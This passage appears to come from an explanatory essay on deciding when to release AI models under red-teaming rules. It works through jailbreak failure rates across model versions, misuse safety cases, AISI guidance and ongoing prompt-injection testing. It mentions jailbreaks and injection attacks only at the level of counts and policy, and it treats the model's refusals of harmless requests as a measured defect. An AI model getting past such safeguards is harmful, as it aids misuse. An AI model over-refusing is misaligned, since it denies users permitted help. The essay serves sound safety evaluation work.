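Suppose a developer applies the rule to a model. The red team spends 2,000 hours on version 4 and finds nine severe failures, or 4.5 per 1,000 hours. The developer trains version 5 against them, and the team finds no severe failures in the first 300 hours of testing it. The rule still requires 2,000 hours before the final test. At the old rate, the team would find nothing in 300 hours about 26% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of improvement.

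After the full 2,000 hours, the team has found three severe failures, or 1.5 per 1,000 hours. If the old rate still applied, the team would find three or fewer only about 2% of the time, so version 5 has probably improved, provided the testers' skill and methods haven't changed.

The developer patches the three failures to produce version 6. In the replay, one old attack works again, and the model now refuses 3.1% of harmless requests close to the forbidden subjects, which is above the limit. After more training, version 7 resists every old attack and refuses 1.8% of those harmless requests. The developer freezes it and begins the final test.

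One of the 72 testers finds a severe jailbreak after 31 hours. Version 7 fails because, at the same 2.5% error, the upper bound is now 7.5%, which is above 5% even though the observed rate is only 1.4%. The developer patches the jailbreak, repeats the replay and the false-refusal checks, and recruits 72 new people to attack version 8. None of them succeeds, so the developer releases it.

Two months later, the developer wants to let the model run code. The final test didn't cover this tool, so the cycle reopens. It would also reopen if another company released a much better attacking model, even if the product hadn't changed, because the rule covers attackers who have the best publicly available models.

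The rule would often reject a good model. If only 1% of such people could break the model, there would be a 48% chance that all 72 would fail. Testing 110 people and allowing one success would raise the chance of passing to 70% with the same protection against unsafe models. But if someone did succeed, the developer would know of a severe jailbreak, and fixing it before release would produce a version that nobody had put through the final test.

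The claim is also limited to finding one severe jailbreak in 40 hours. A harmful project may take several steps, and the risk then depends on whether the attacker keeps their progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many failed test attacks would support a claim about such a project. Suppose it has three steps, the attacker gets 100 attempts, and the developer wants 95% confidence that the chance of completing the project is at most 1%. By the paper's approximate formula, about 65 failed test attacks are enough if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but about 765 are needed if the attacker keeps each completed step. Someone collecting answers from a chatbot keeps them all, so the larger figure is more relevant. The calculation assumes that real attackers are no more likely than the testers to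 succeed at each step, which the tests can't confirm.

### Safety cases for misuse

A rule based on how many attackers succeed doesn't account for how much harm they would cause. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use red-teaming results to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated threshold.

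One method starts by measuring how long red-teamers take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer then estimates how much this delay would reduce misuse. If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them per day, their project takes r/Q days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them.

For a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a project needs 60 answers and the attacker can use two per day. The project takes 30 days without safeguards, or 90 days if the safeguards add a day per answer. Suppose 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days, but only 10% would persist for 90. If ten people start each year, and 5% of those who persist succeed, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.05 per year. The developer then subtracts the number expected if the AI system didn't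 exist, say 0.02, and multiplies the result by the expected damage per success. The product is the risk that the system adds, which the developer compares with the threshold.

This directly connects the effort needed for a jailbreak to a release decision, but the result depends on numbers that nobody knows well, such as how many people would keep trying for 90 days. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates but warn that too much caution could produce false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

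The developer in their example follows three policies:

1. It releases the system only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. It keeps testing the safeguards after release, and lets red-teamers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as a real attacker would.
3. If it expects the risk to exceed the threshold, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

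The one-month limit is an assumption that the developer has to justify. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because the harmful project took a long time. A month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

Clymer and colleagues also recognise that red-teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. The developer they describe pays bonuses for successful attacks and removes contractors who do much worse than the others. This could keep individuals motivated, but it wouldn't detect a decline in the whole group, since nobody would stand out. Testing the group on an older model with known failures would be a better check.

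To keep the safeguards from learning the red team's particular methods, the developer trains on the team's queries only when patching vulnerabilities. In a train-and-patch cycle, most of the important training falls under that exception, so the illustrative rule lets the developer use each group of final testers only once.

The UK AI Security Institute's guidance is less specific about numbers. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps:

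1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that will keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

A developer can use these steps for many kinds of risk, but still has to decide how much evidence is enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to decide, by setting thresholds for what the tests measure. The illustrative rule fits within the same five steps, but its threshold is for successful attackers instead of expected harm, which makes it easier to check but less informative about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

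### Releasing a model when the search never ends

OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, which implies that adversarial training has no final round. It compares the problem to online scams, which keep changing as people learn to recognise them. After its automated attacker found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model without claiming to have found every weakness.

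It makes sense to keep searching after release, because many more people can then attack the system and attackers get better tools. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues for extensive testing before and after release, and for better ways for outside researchers to report what they find. Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification.

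A developer has to decide whether to release each version. For an update to an existing product, it can compare the new version with the one people are already using. If the update resists more attacks and has no serious new weaknesses, releasing it reduces the risk even if many failures remain. A more capable model or a new tool can't be judged this way, because the developer could also keep it unreleased. The developer then needs to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a promise to keep patching isn't enough by itself.

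The promise to reopen the cycle is also much less useful if the developer releases the model's parameters, since it can't patch downloaded copies. A rule for such a model can't rely on that promise to limit harm, and it has to cover attackers who can remove external safeguards and retrain the model.

A developer that commits to endless testing of a model it still controls should set conditions for restricting access as well as for release. Otherwise, it can respond to every new jailbreak, however serious, by promising another patch. When Amazon reported its Fable 5 jailbreak, Anthropic and the US government had apparently not agreed on such conditions, and they had to argue about withdrawing the model while it was in use.
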